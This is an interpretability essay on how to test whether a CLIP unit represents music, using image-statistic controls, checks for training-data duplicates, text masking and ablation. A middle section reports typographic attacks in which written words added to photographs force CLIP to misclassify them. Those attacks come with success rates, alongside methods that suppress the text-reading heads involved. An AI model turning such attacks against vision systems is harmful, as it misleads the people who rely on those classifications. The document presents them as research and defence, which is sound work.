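CLIP's own output vectors would be a bad measure of how similar the test images look. If CLIP represents music, its vectors for musical images will be closer together because of their theme. A tester who used distant vectors to choose "different-looking" musical images would tend to choose the ones CLIP had failed to recognise as musical. A unit that does represent music could then fail the test.

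Simple image statistics avoid the problem because they don't need training on objects or captions. Tater and colleagues used several that would work here. They recorded the distribution of hue, saturation and brightness, and the directions of edges in each part of the image. For texture, they counted how often particular brightness values occur side by side and compared each pixel with its neighbours. They also used GIST, which summarises the layout of the whole scene.

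These statistics miss many similarities and differences between images. Shuffling an image's pixels leaves its colour distribution unchanged, while moving an object to the other side of the frame can greatly change the layout. None of the statistics show that a piano photographed from above and an accordion photographed from the side both have a keyboard. Two images can therefore count as different even if they share a part that the unit detects.

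The early layers of a trained network can pick up more complex patterns, such as particular curves and textures. It is hard to decide which layers count as early, because Ding and colleagues found that features for objects gained influence gradually through CLIP's layers, so no single layer separates appearance from meaning. A tester can repeat the analysis with several layers of a network other than the one under test. Averaging activations over patches discards the layout, while comparing them patch by patch makes a shifted copy of an image look different from the original.

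Distances between the final outputs of a vision-only model such as DINOv2 reflect what kind of thing an image shows as well as how it looks, even though no captions were used in training. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a 40-layer DINOv2 and looked for features that matched categories broader than ImageNet's classes. For each feature, they found the smallest category in WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary, that contained all the classes that activated the feature. The feature's coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate it. In layer 36, 90 features responded to more than one class and had a coverage of 1.0. Their categories included whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

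If DINOv2 places a flute near a bassoon partly because both are woodwinds, using its distances to rule out shared appearance also rules out some of the shared concept. This problem is greatest when the tester later compares CLIP with DINOv2. If DINOv2 itself groups images by musical theme, musical images would count as similar-looking, and the test would discount the property it was meant to find. The coverage score can't show whether DINOv2 does this, because WordNet's hierarchy groups things by kind rather than by theme. A feature that responded to accordions, microphones and stages would have very low coverage, since the smallest category containing all three also includes a vast range of other man-made things.

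Human ratings have a similar weakness. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* reports more than 1.3 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out from sets of object names, covering 1,388 nouns. The similarities derived from these judgements correlated at 0.83 with those derived from pictures of the objects. The people judging names saw no pictures, so much of what people judge when they compare pictures is probably meaning. However, the word judgements missed aspects of the pictures related to colour and texture.

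Raters therefore need specific instructions, such as to compare the colours or the arrangement of light and dark areas. Blurring the images or turning them upside down makes the objects harder to recognise, which should help raters follow those instructions. But blurring also removes fine detail that the unit may respond to, so blurred images can't show that two pictures differ in texture.

Since every measure misses something, the tester should use several and check whether the concept effect holds under each. Before running CLIP on the finished test set, it is also worth checking that a simple classifier given only colour, texture and layout statistics can't distinguish the musical images from their partners. If the classifier is right 70% of the time on pairs it wasn't trained on, the two groups still differ in some simple visible way, and a surface unit could respond to the same difference.

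### What images of abstract words have in common

The 2024 study by Tater and colleagues gives a good reason for such an audit. They collected images for about 500 very abstract and 500 very concrete nouns from Bing and Flickr, and measured how similar each noun's images were to each other in colour, texture and other respects. They then trained classifiers to predict from these similarities whether a noun was abstract or concrete.

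The combination of basic features gave the best results for both image sources and every number of images per noun. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels did worse, and adding its features to the basic ones helped little. Differences in colour and texture would be enough for a network to separate images of abstract words from images of concrete ones, so this separation does not by itself show that the network grasps abstraction. The classifiers used only how much a noun's images varied, so an audit of a musical test set should compare variation within each group as well as average colour and texture.

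The basic features were far less useful for identifying individual concepts. Tater and colleagues took each image, found its 25 nearest neighbours among the images of all the nouns, and counted how many belonged to the same noun. With about 25,000 images, chance would give roughly 0.1%. These are some of the average percentages:

| Features compared | Bing, abstract | Bing, concrete | Flickr, abstract | Flickr, concrete |
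|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| Basic features combined | 0.64 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer | 2.83 | 26.44 | 3.71 | 6.67 |

The results depend on where the images come from. The vision transformer's figure for concrete nouns is four times as high with Bing as with Flickr, and colour works better for abstract nouns than for concrete ones on Flickr but not on Bing. Colour alone also scores several times higher than chance. Some of the apparent shared meaning in a set of images may therefore be shared colour, and a tester who takes all the musical images from one website risks measuring features typical of that site's images.

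Tater and colleagues did not test CLIP in these experiments. Naber, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2025), in *Evaluating Textual and Visual Semantic Neighborhoods of Abstract and Concrete Concepts*, included both CLIP's image encoder and DINOv2. They averaged each model's vectors for up to 35 Bing images per noun, then listed the 25 nearest nouns from a pool of 5,448. They made similar lists with language models and measured how far the lists for a noun overlapped. If $O$ is the average share of neighbours that two lists have in common and $O_{\text{rand}}$ is the share expected by chance, their score is

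$$\text{NAS} = \frac{O - O_{\text{rand}}}{1 - O_{\text{rand}}}$$

which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical lists. With 25 neighbours, chance is only about 0.005, so the score is almost the same as the raw overlap.

The best match between an image model and a language model scored 0.14 for abstract nouns and 0.26 for concrete ones. The two models shared about 3.6 and 6.6 of the 25 neighbours, respectively, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Two image models agreed much better with each other, scoring up to 0.50 for abstract nouns and 0.58 for concrete ones. So pictures of abstract words carry some of the words' meaning, but image models organise them quite differently from language models.

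This is weak evidence about a music unit. Nouns such as "grief" and "sadness" could become neighbours because people illustrate both with dark, bluish pictures. Bing selects images partly by their accompanying text, so some of the structure may come from the search engine, and Naber and colleagues acknowledge that its rankings introduce bias. Their averages also describe whole vectors rather than single units. Adding images brought the lists into closer agreement, but the gains levelled off after 20 to 25 images per noun. That is a reasonable minimum for each kind of musical image, though a single unit's responses may be noisier than an average over whole vectors.

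Several datasets come closer to what a tester needs because they contain images that are alike in ways other than appearance. GeneCIS, a 2023 benchmark that Tater and colleagues describe, tests whether a model can switch between kinds of similarity, such as colour, texture or a particular element of the scene. Even strong CLIP models struggled with it. *AbsVis* contains three images for each of 225 nouns, with people's explanations of the abstract ideas they saw in them. *AbsVis* also describes the Visual Abstractions Dataset (2025), which has 180 images for 12 abstract concepts. A 2026 benchmark by Ghosh, Liu and Jiang, which Ding and colleagues cite, covers visual metonymy, in which a picture shows one thing to convey a related one. For example, a baton might convey an orchestra.

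These collections could supply ideas for musical images. At least one of them, *AbsVis*, does not pair its images with look-alikes that lack the theme, so a tester would have to add those.

### Drawings that CLIP may have seen in training

Line drawings are a weaker test than they seem, because CLIP's training data contain many of them. A drawing of a violin has none of the colour or texture of a photograph, but CLIP may respond to it only because it learned about drawn violins separately from photographed ones, or even because its training data included that very picture.

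In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP on data from which they had removed close matches to the test images. The data came from LAION-400M, an open collection of image-text pairs, which they had cut to about 200 million pairs by removing duplicates. One of their test sets was ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's classes. They found near duplicates of 3.1% of its images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP's accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% for sketches without a close counterpart in the training data to 69% for those with near-exact copies.

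To decide what to remove, they used ImageNet as a yardstick:

1. They added ImageNet's training images to the LAION data, with simple captions that named the class.
2. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and noted how similar it was.
3. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on what remained.

Removing 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, left a training set no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. Networks trained only on ImageNet that perform as well on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's success but can't explain most of it.

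They measured similarity with another CLIP model, which is somewhat circular. If that model gave a low similarity score to a training image that did resemble a test sketch, the image stayed in the training data. They also pointed out a larger problem. The procedure removes sketches of dogs that resemble a test sketch of a dog, but it leaves sketches of cats and other things, from which CLIP can learn what sketches in general look like.

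Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) closed much of that gap a year later with *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, which tried to remove drawings, paintings and other renditions from the training data altogether. They hand-labelled 19,000 images from the reduced LAION collection and 12,000 from standard test sets, and trained classifiers to recognise photographs and renditions. An image counted as a photograph if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. With strict thresholds, this produced separate training sets of 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the heavily pruned training set from the 2023 study.

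They then trained CLIP models on equally large sets that differed in how many renditions they contained:

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% |
| Random LAION images | 37.62% | 40.66% |

Removing renditions from training roughly halved accuracy on them and hardly affected accuracy on photographs. On test sets from which the researchers had also removed images in the wrong style, the model trained only on photographs scored 17.81% on renditions, and the model trained on random images scored 39.58%. Even 17.81% is well above guessing among hundreds of classes, so CLIP learns something about renditions from photographs. The score may slightly overstate how much, because about 5% of the images that the classifier accepted as photographs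 in a held-out sample were not clearly photographs.

The two studies are consistent. CLIP doesn't need to have trained on a near copy of a particular sketch, but it does need to have trained on sketches. The more photographs a training set contained, the fewer renditions the model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

CLIP probably saw both photographs and drawings of violins in training, so a music unit that responds to both has not extended its response to an unfamiliar style. This doesn't count against the claim that the unit responds to music, because that claim is partly about what captions teach, and captions may have taught CLIP to connect the two kinds of image. The greater risk is that the unit responds to a test picture because a near copy appeared in training with a musical caption. For models trained on LAION, a tester can search the training data for close matches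 and report the unit's responses separately for test images with and without a match. OpenAI has not released the training images for the original CLIP, so testers need new photographs and drawings for that model.

Drawings also keep an object's outline, so they control for colour and texture but not for shape. Models trained without captions can recognise them well. When Olson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's output, using ordinary ImageNet photographs, the classifier for DINOv2 recognised 62.18% of the sketches and the one for CLIP 53.50%. A unit that responds to a drawn violin could therefore be detecting the violin's shape. Sheet music and a conductor without an orchestra don't share an instrument's outline, so comparing the unit's responses to them with its responses to the crochet chart and the auctioneer is a better test of whether it responds to a theme.

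## Separating pictures of music from written words

Words in concert photographs, such as a band's name on a drum, are harder to control for than stage lights. A band's name is evidence of music, so a model that reads it will often identify music correctly. A unit that responded only to musical words could activate on posters, record sleeves and amplifiers, and its top-activating images would look as varied as those of a music unit.

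### Why CLIP learns to read

Captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture. The caption of a record sleeve, for example, usually includes the title printed on it. CLIP is trained to find the right caption among thousands, and reading the title narrows the choice much further than recognising that the picture shows a record. According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read.

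*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* measures how often captions in LAION-2B repeat text shown in the image. A text detector found writing in 54.6% of nearly two billion images, and in a third of all the images at least one detected word also appeared in the caption. Overall, 15.4% of caption words exactly matched text in the image. The figure rises to 30.5% if small spelling differences are ignored to allow for the detector's mistakes.

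These figures may be too high for the web in general, because OpenAI's CLIP helped select the pairs in LAION-2B and gives higher scores to images whose text repeats the caption. In CC12M, a smaller collection filtered without CLIP, 6.2% of caption words matched exactly. The original CLIP's training images are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the same figure for them.

The same researchers trained small CLIP models on different selections of 12 million image-caption pairs from LAION. With a vision transformer as the image encoder, the model trained on a random selection reached 31.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.0% for the one trained on images without detected text and 12.9% for the one trained only on images containing text. CLIP can therefore learn to recognise objects without training on images that contain text, and may even learn to recognise them better that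 way.

They also trained a larger model on 107 million pairs without detected text. To measure how well it reads, they compared its vectors for pictures of single words with its vectors for the words themselves. The average cosine similarity was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for an OpenCLIP model. Their model recognised 52.6% of ImageNet images, while the other two, which had far more training data, recognised 63.3% and 66.6%.

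This model's weights are public, so a tester can search it for a music unit. Finding one would show that captions can produce such a unit with very little help from writing in the images. A failed search would be weaker evidence, because the training set was smaller and different versions of CLIP develop different neurons.

### Words shown as pictures

The multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 often responded to several words related to their subject. A neuron for yellow responded to the colour and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", and a happiness neuron responded to smiles and the word "joy".

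The researchers also built a vector for each word by recording the activations that a picture of the word produced and subtracting the average over many words. The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" included "Christ", "God" and "Bible". Those of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", so the vectors captured spelling as well as meaning. Without the subtraction, two words could have a cosine similarity of 0.98, largely because every image showed black letters on a white background. For the same reason, a unit's response to a picture of the word "music" means little unless compared with its responses to pictures of other words.

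Some neurons respond mainly to spelling. One detects words ending in "-ing", and its response depends roughly on how many letters must change to produce that ending. To rule out a response to spelling, a tester can pair musical words with non-musical words that look similar, such as "choir" with "chair", "drum" with "drug" and "violin" with "violet". A unit that responds to meaning should respond more strongly to the musical word in each pair, and should also respond to musical words that look quite different from these, such as "lullaby".

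Words in other languages can help if their spellings differ from the English. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responded to "thank you", "merci", "danke" and "gracias". For a similar test, "Geige", the German for violin, would be better than the French "musique" or the German "Musik", which look like "music".

Goh and colleagues also showed that written words can override the rest of a picture. They called this a typographic attack. When they placed the word "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with a probability of 95.5%. They then tried several attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs each:

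| Text added | Intended wrong answer | Share of pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The attack with dollar signs works through a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". OpenAI reported that activating this neuron could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Neither "meow" nor "$$$" spells the name of the class, so CLIP must have learned an association between the text and the animal or object. But the success rates are not typical of arbitrary words, because the team searched for text that would work well.

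### When a response to a word supports the concept

A unit's response to the word "music" supports the claim that the unit represents music if it also responds to musical pictures without text. The letters of "lullaby" share no shape, colour or background with a picture of a violinist or a disco ball, so a unit that responds to all three is unlikely to be detecting a simple surface cue.

But if the unit responds to concert photographs only when they contain a legible banner, it is responding to the words rather than to the rest of the picture. It might still respond to what the words mean, for example more strongly to "choir" than to "chair", but it would be a unit for musical words. Its responses would not be evidence that CLIP recognises what a boombox and a performer have in common.

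A unit that responds to both words and text-free pictures still might not represent music, because a polysemantic unit could respond to an unrelated selection of each. One way to check is to show the model the same 30 musical subjects as text-free pictures and as words. If the unit represents music, it should respond to most of the subjects in both forms. If it responds to pictures of violins and accordions but the only words it responds to are "rock" and "bass", it may be combining two separate detectors.

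### Attempts to separate reading from seeing

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, asked whether CLIP's output vectors separate the ability to recognize what an image shows from the ability to read words in it. They first used only the image encoder to match photographs with pictures of written class names. Among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the correct name came first for 10.6% of photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The vector for a photograph therefore has something in common with the vector for a picture of its written name.

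CLIP could also read random letter strings. Given 20,000 candidates, it matched pictures of these strings to the correct string 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. It had almost certainly never seen most of the random strings, so it must be able to recognise spelling without relying on meaning.

To separate the abilities, Materzyńska and colleagues learned a linear map that reduces each output vector $u$ from 512 numbers to 256:

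$$u' = Wu, \qquad \text{penalty} = \lVert I - WW^{\top} \rVert$$

The matrix $W$ is trained to keep photographs close to their class names and to copies of the same photographs with words added, while pushing pictures of words away from the words they spell. A penalty keeps the rows of $W$ close to perpendicular and close to length one, so $W$ mostly selects directions from the original space without distorting them.

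This "forget to spell" map almost eliminated CLIP's ability to read. Accuracy at matching pictures of real words to the words fell from 76.3% to 1.4%. The researchers also took 180 photographs of 20 kinds of object with misleading handwritten labels, and accuracy on these rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, so CLIP kept most of its ability to recognise objects.

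The opposite map, "learn to spell", was trained to keep information about written text and discard everything else. With only 64 numbers per vector, it matched pictures of real words to the words 91.9% of the time but recognised only 0.2% of ImageNet photographs. Reading and object recognition are therefore largely separable at CLIP's output. But the maps act only on that output, so they can't remove text information from a neuron in layer 10.

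Later methods examine the inside of the image encoder. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the class token at every layer of five OpenCLIP models, using photographs with a misleading class name written on them. Probe accuracy for the object improved gradually, while accuracy for the written word was poor in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% by the end. The reported music unit is in that second half, so it could well receive information about words.

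Hufe and colleagues traced this information to the attention steps. Each step has several heads, and each head separately determines what information passes between patches. The researchers wrote text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, the share of the class token's attention to the patches that went to the text. They then switched off the heads with the highest shares one at a time. They left a head off if this improved accuracy on photographs with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point.

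This switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model, including eight of the 144 in the smallest. The models could still read to some extent. On a standard set of word images, with a short list of possible answers for each, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Across all the models and two lengths of list, accuracy fell by between 8 and 31 percentage points.

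Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found text-reading heads without class labels. They trained sparse networks to learn separate features for each head in the last fifth of the layers, then collected the images that activated each feature. A feature's "clarity" is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for those images. They classified heads whose features had unusually low clarity as text-reading, because the images for each feature seemed to have only writing in common.

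Clarity, like the monosemanticity score, would give a music feature a low score, so a head that carries musical themes could be mistaken for one that processes written text. Suppressing that head might silence the music unit, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the unit depended on text. Liu and colleagues' other score is safer for this purpose. They add text at a known position and calculate how much the patches there contribute to each feature. The two scores usually agree about heads in the late layers, but they may not agree about a head that carries a theme.

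The table shows how each method affected object recognition. The models and photographs differ between methods, so the useful comparison is between the before and after scores in each row.

| Method | Accuracy with misleading text | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues, output map | 49.4% → 77.2% | 56.7% → 50.4% |
| Hufe and colleagues, smallest model, heads off | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% |
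| Hufe and colleagues, smallest model, text blurred | 46.9% → 68.5% | 74.4% → 74.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, average of five models, clarity score | 45.6% → 82.4% | 81.5% → 80.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, average of five models, added-text score | 45.6% → 75.8% | 81.5% → 81.1% |

In the largest model Liu and colleagues tested, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, a loss hidden in their averages. They reduced it to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was larger than it usually is for images without text. This also made the gain on photographs with misleading text smaller, with average accuracy under the clarity method at 76.8% instead of 82.4%.

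All these tests of the model's remaining abilities use categories such as objects, dishes or aircraft. A model could keep nearly all its accuracy on them while losing a theme such as music, so anyone who suppresses reading heads has to test the music unit again on text-free images. Hufe and colleagues also changed only the class token and left the text information in the patches intact, so a neuron's activation summed over the patches could still respond to words.

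### Masking text and adding words

Blurring the text in the image avoids this problem, because the model never receives the letters. Hufe and colleagues tried this for comparison, using a text detector to find the writing and then blurring it strongly. Blurring protected all five CLIP models from misleading text better than switching off heads did, and it changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 percentage points.

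A tester should check the detector's output by eye, because it may miss small or stylised lettering, such as a band's logo, or mistake musical notation for writing and blur the notes. Photographs that appear free of text need checking too, since Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright notices in ordinary ImageNet photographs that strongly engaged a text-reading head.

Blurring also hides what is behind the letters and leaves an unnatural patch, and either could lower the unit's response. The test therefore needs a control copy of each photograph, with an area of the same size blurred somewhere else. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, painting over all the detected text lowered the average match between image and caption from 0.336 to 0.297, but painting over the areas where other images had text also lowered it, to 0.326. About a quarter of the apparent effect of the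 text therefore came from the alteration itself.

Suppose two units give these mean activations, with the non-musical partners chosen to look like the musical photographs:

| Photographs | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Musical, unaltered | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Musical, another area blurred | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Musical, text blurred | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Non-musical partners, text blurred | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The effect of the text is the second row minus the third, which is 0.3 for unit A and 2.9 for unit B. The response to music without text is the third row minus the fourth, which is 2.7 for unit A and 0.1 for unit B. Unit A responds mostly to musical pictures and slightly more when words are present, while unit B responds almost only to the words. Unaltered photographs alone would not distinguish the two units.

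The tester can also add words to text-free photographs. One copy of a coffee mill photograph might carry the word "violin" and another the word "violet", in the same font and position. Because both copies contain lettering, the difference between the unit's responses to them measures the effect of the musical word. Adding "violet" to a photograph of a concert tests whether unrelated text interferes with the unit's response to music. If the response falls sharply, the unit's recall on an ordinary collection will be too low for photographs of music that contain a lot of unrelated writing.

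Text in scripts that the model can't read provides another control. Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP understood a word in a non-Latin script, although it recognised many scripts and activated neurons for the regions that use them. The original CLIP should therefore be unable to read the musical words on a concert poster in Japanese, even though the image still looks like a poster. Versions trained on other data may be able to read Japanese, so the tester should first check whether the model can match pictures of the words with their English translations. The tester can also use random strings of Latin letters, which CLIP can spell out but which have no meaning. A unit that responds as strongly to them as to "lullaby" is responding to lettering or spelling rather than music.

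### Networks that take in both words and image patches

CLIP's image encoder receives words only as pixels. Many newer models, however, pass text and an image encoder's patch vectors through a single language model, so the same neuron can be active for text and images.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* describes an early example, a water neuron. Another neuron, in layer 14 of the language model GPT-J, responds to horses in images and makes the model more likely to output related words next. These neurons are unlikely to depend on reading words in the pictures, because the image encoder was trained without text.

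Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, searched for such neurons in two models built to describe images, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They waited until a model was about to write a noun, then scored each neuron's contribution to that word:

$$s_{k,t} = h_k\,(r_t \cdot d_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the neuron's activation at that moment, $d_k$ is the vector it adds to the stream, and $r_t$ is the direction that makes word $t$ more likely. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and makes the word more likely. The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the later layers.

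Pan and colleagues then tested whether the same neurons ranked highest when they shuffled the image patches and when they compared different images of the same thing. They report that the neurons were stable in both tests and specific to particular concepts, and that disturbing them could change the model's description or turn it into gibberish.

However, the score depends on which words a neuron promotes. If LLaVA is about to write "guitar", neurons that promote "guitar" will score highly, whatever they respond to. The method therefore finds neurons that help turn a picture into a word, but these may not respond both to seeing a guitar and to reading about one. The horse neuron is limited as evidence in the same way, because it too is linked to text through the words it promotes.

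To test whether a neuron also responds to written descriptions of music, a researcher could choose the neuron using text-free photographs of music and then give the model written passages with no image. The passages should come in matched pairs, such as "She drew the bow across the strings" and "She drew the bow and aimed at the target". Activations may have different ranges for image patches and words, so the researcher should calculate the neuron's AUROC separately for each. A music neuron should score well on both.

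This is a stricter test than showing CLIP a picture of a word. A word on a poster has a font, a colour and a background, and a neuron may respond to it because similar lettering often appears at concerts. Text given to a language model has no appearance, so if a neuron responds both to musical photographs without text and to written passages about music, a shared visible property can't explain it.

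Text in the photographs still needs to be masked. Hufe and colleagues point out that LLaVA uses the patch vectors as well as the class token, so text in an image can reach the language model even after their method has removed much of it from the class token. A neuron that passes the test could still be polysemantic or a topic feature, since people write about guitars and stages together just as they photograph them together. The neuron would also belong to the language model, which has learned from far more text than captions, so finding it would not establish that CLIP's image encoder has a music unit.

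## Testing whether the model uses the unit

A unit could pass every test so far without affecting how CLIP matches images with captions, because those tests only record the unit's responses, which later layers may not use. To find out, a tester has to change the unit's activation and see whether the match changes.

### Selective units can be unimportant

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether the most selective units in a network are also the most important. They trained networks to classify images, set units' activations to zero one at a time, and measured how much the loss rose on test images. They called a unit selective if it responded much more to one class than to the rest. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the rise in loss (0.095). In a convolutional network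 for small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to be less important.

An average drop in accuracy across all classes can hide a large drop in one of them. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) measured the largest drop in accuracy that removing each unit caused in any single class. This drop was still only weakly correlated with the unit's selectivity, with an absolute correlation of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared removing single units with removing random directions, obtained by rotating the units' activations. Removing a single unit concentrated the damage more in particular classes, although the difference in overall accuracy was small.

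A tester who suppresses a music unit should measure the change in accuracy on musical images separately. Only about 3% of ImageNet is musical, so even a loss of 20 percentage points on those images would lower overall accuracy by 0.6 points.

Suppressing a unit also can't show that a network needed to develop it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point about class selectivity and describes a different experiment, which adds a term to the training loss to encourage or discourage selective units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. The same could be true of selectivity for themes. If suppressing the music unit worsens CLIP's performance, that particular model relies on the unit, but another model could match musical captions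 equally well with the information spread over many neurons.

### Changing one feature and nothing else

To stop a neuron, the tester replaces its activation $h_k$ with zero, or with its average over many images, and runs the rest of the model. Morcos and colleagues found that using the average hurt performance more than using zero in their networks, so both are worth trying. In ViT-B/16, the tester has to do this for all 197 vectors, because later attention steps can carry the neuron's output from any patch to the class token.

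A sparse feature takes more work, because it belongs to the autoencoder and not to CLIP. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, set out a procedure with six steps:

1. Encode CLIP's activation vector $x$ into feature activations and compute the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
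3. Change the activation of the chosen feature from $z_k$ to a new value $z'_k$, such as zero.
4. Decode the altered features to get a new reconstruction, $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add the error back, so that $x' = \hat{x}' + e$.
6. Run the rest of the model on $x$ and on $x'$, and compare the outputs.

The fifth step matters because the autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. Substituting the definitions gives

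$$x' = x + (z'_k - z_k)\, f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the feature's direction. Everything the autoencoder failed to capture cancels out, and the activations change along that one direction only. Without the fifth step, the rest of the model would also receive the autoencoder's mistakes. If those mistakes lowered a photograph's match with "music" by 0.03 and removing the feature lowered it by 0.01, the tester would wrongly credit the feature with 0.04.

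### A blue jay without the blue

Stevens and colleagues applied the procedure to a photograph of a blue jay, using an autoencoder with 24,576 features that they had trained on layer 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/16. They selected the patches showing the bird's wing and found the most active feature there. That feature's other top images also showed blue feathers. When they reduced the feature's activation, the predicted species changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

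Three more birds show the same effect. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed the model's prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. Suppressing one for a dark necklace changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, and suppressing one for red feathers changed it from purple finch to field sparrow. Each new species lacks the trait whose feature was suppressed, as expected if the features' labels are correct.

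This evidence comes from only four photographs, however, and Stevens and colleagues do not report how often the method fails or what happens when they suppress other features that are equally active. The second omission matters because a classifier's second choice for a blue jay is likely to be a similar bird, so many disturbances might change the prediction to a nutcracker. The result would be more convincing if suppressing features for the beak or the branch left the prediction unchanged or changed it to some other species.

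The predictions also came from a linear probe that Stevens and colleagues had trained on photographs of 200 bird species, not from CLIP's text encoder. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier built on top of CLIP relies on the feature, but not whether CLIP itself uses the feature to match images with captions. The two can differ. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on the same CLIP vectors, and found that the classifiers relied more on accidental features of the training photographs, while the text prompts had more trouble with ambiguous words and with writing in the image. A test of the music unit should use text prompts, since the claim is about what CLIP learned from captions.

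### What a music test should measure

The tester writes a set $T$ of prompts about music, such as "people playing music together", and a set $C$ of control prompts that could plausibly describe the same sort of photograph, such as "a politician giving a speech". Let $y(x,t)$ be the cosine between image $x$ and prompt $t$. The image's preference for music is

$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} y(x,t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} y(x,t)$$

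and the effect of a unit is the drop in $m(x)$ when the tester suppresses it. The control prompts are necessary because a clumsy intervention can damage the image vector in general, which lowers its cosine with every prompt.

Single-word prompts are risky. Dreyer and colleagues found more than 220 cases in which a component of CLIP raised an image's match with the wrong ImageNet class, often because the class name had two meanings, as "crane" does. "Rock", "bass" and "band" would cause the same problem. Adding a phrase such as "an image of" helped more with misleading text in the image than with double meanings, so the prompt should make the intended meaning clear.

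The tester should then suppress other units in the same way. These are invented results for 100 musical photographs and their non-musical partners:

| What the tester suppresses | Drop in $m$, musical photographs | Drop in $m$, partners |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate music unit | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Random units, equally active (average) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Random directions, equally large change (average) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
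| Stage-lighting unit | 0.012 | 0.012 |

At a temperature of 0.01, a drop of 0.020 cuts the odds of a musical prompt against a control prompt by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.

The random units used as controls have to be as active as the candidate on the same photographs, because suppressing a neuron changes the stream by its activation $h_k$ times the length of its output vector $d_k$. If the music unit has an activation of 4 and the control an activation of 0.2, with output vectors of equal length, suppressing the music unit changes the stream 20 times as much. A larger effect would then not be evidence that the unit matters for music. Units that are naturally as active can be hard to find, so changes of the same length in random directions are a useful second control, although they may push the activations into states that no photograph produces. Judging a single candidate takes many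 controls. If the candidate has a larger effect than all of 100 comparable units, the probability of that happening by luck is about 1%.

The last row of the table shows that a unit can affect these tests without being a music unit. CLIP may well use stage lighting as evidence of a concert, so suppressing a lighting unit lowers the match between concert photographs and musical prompts. In a test without the partners, the lighting unit would look like a weaker music unit. But suppressing it has an equal effect on photographs of politicians, which shows that its effect isn't specific to music.

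Dreyer and colleagues found a real such case in a version of CLIP for skin diseases. A linear classifier was trained on the model's vectors, and one of the components that contributed most to its "not melanoma" verdict responded to a red hue in the background. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier was certainly using the component, but the component detected a surface cue.

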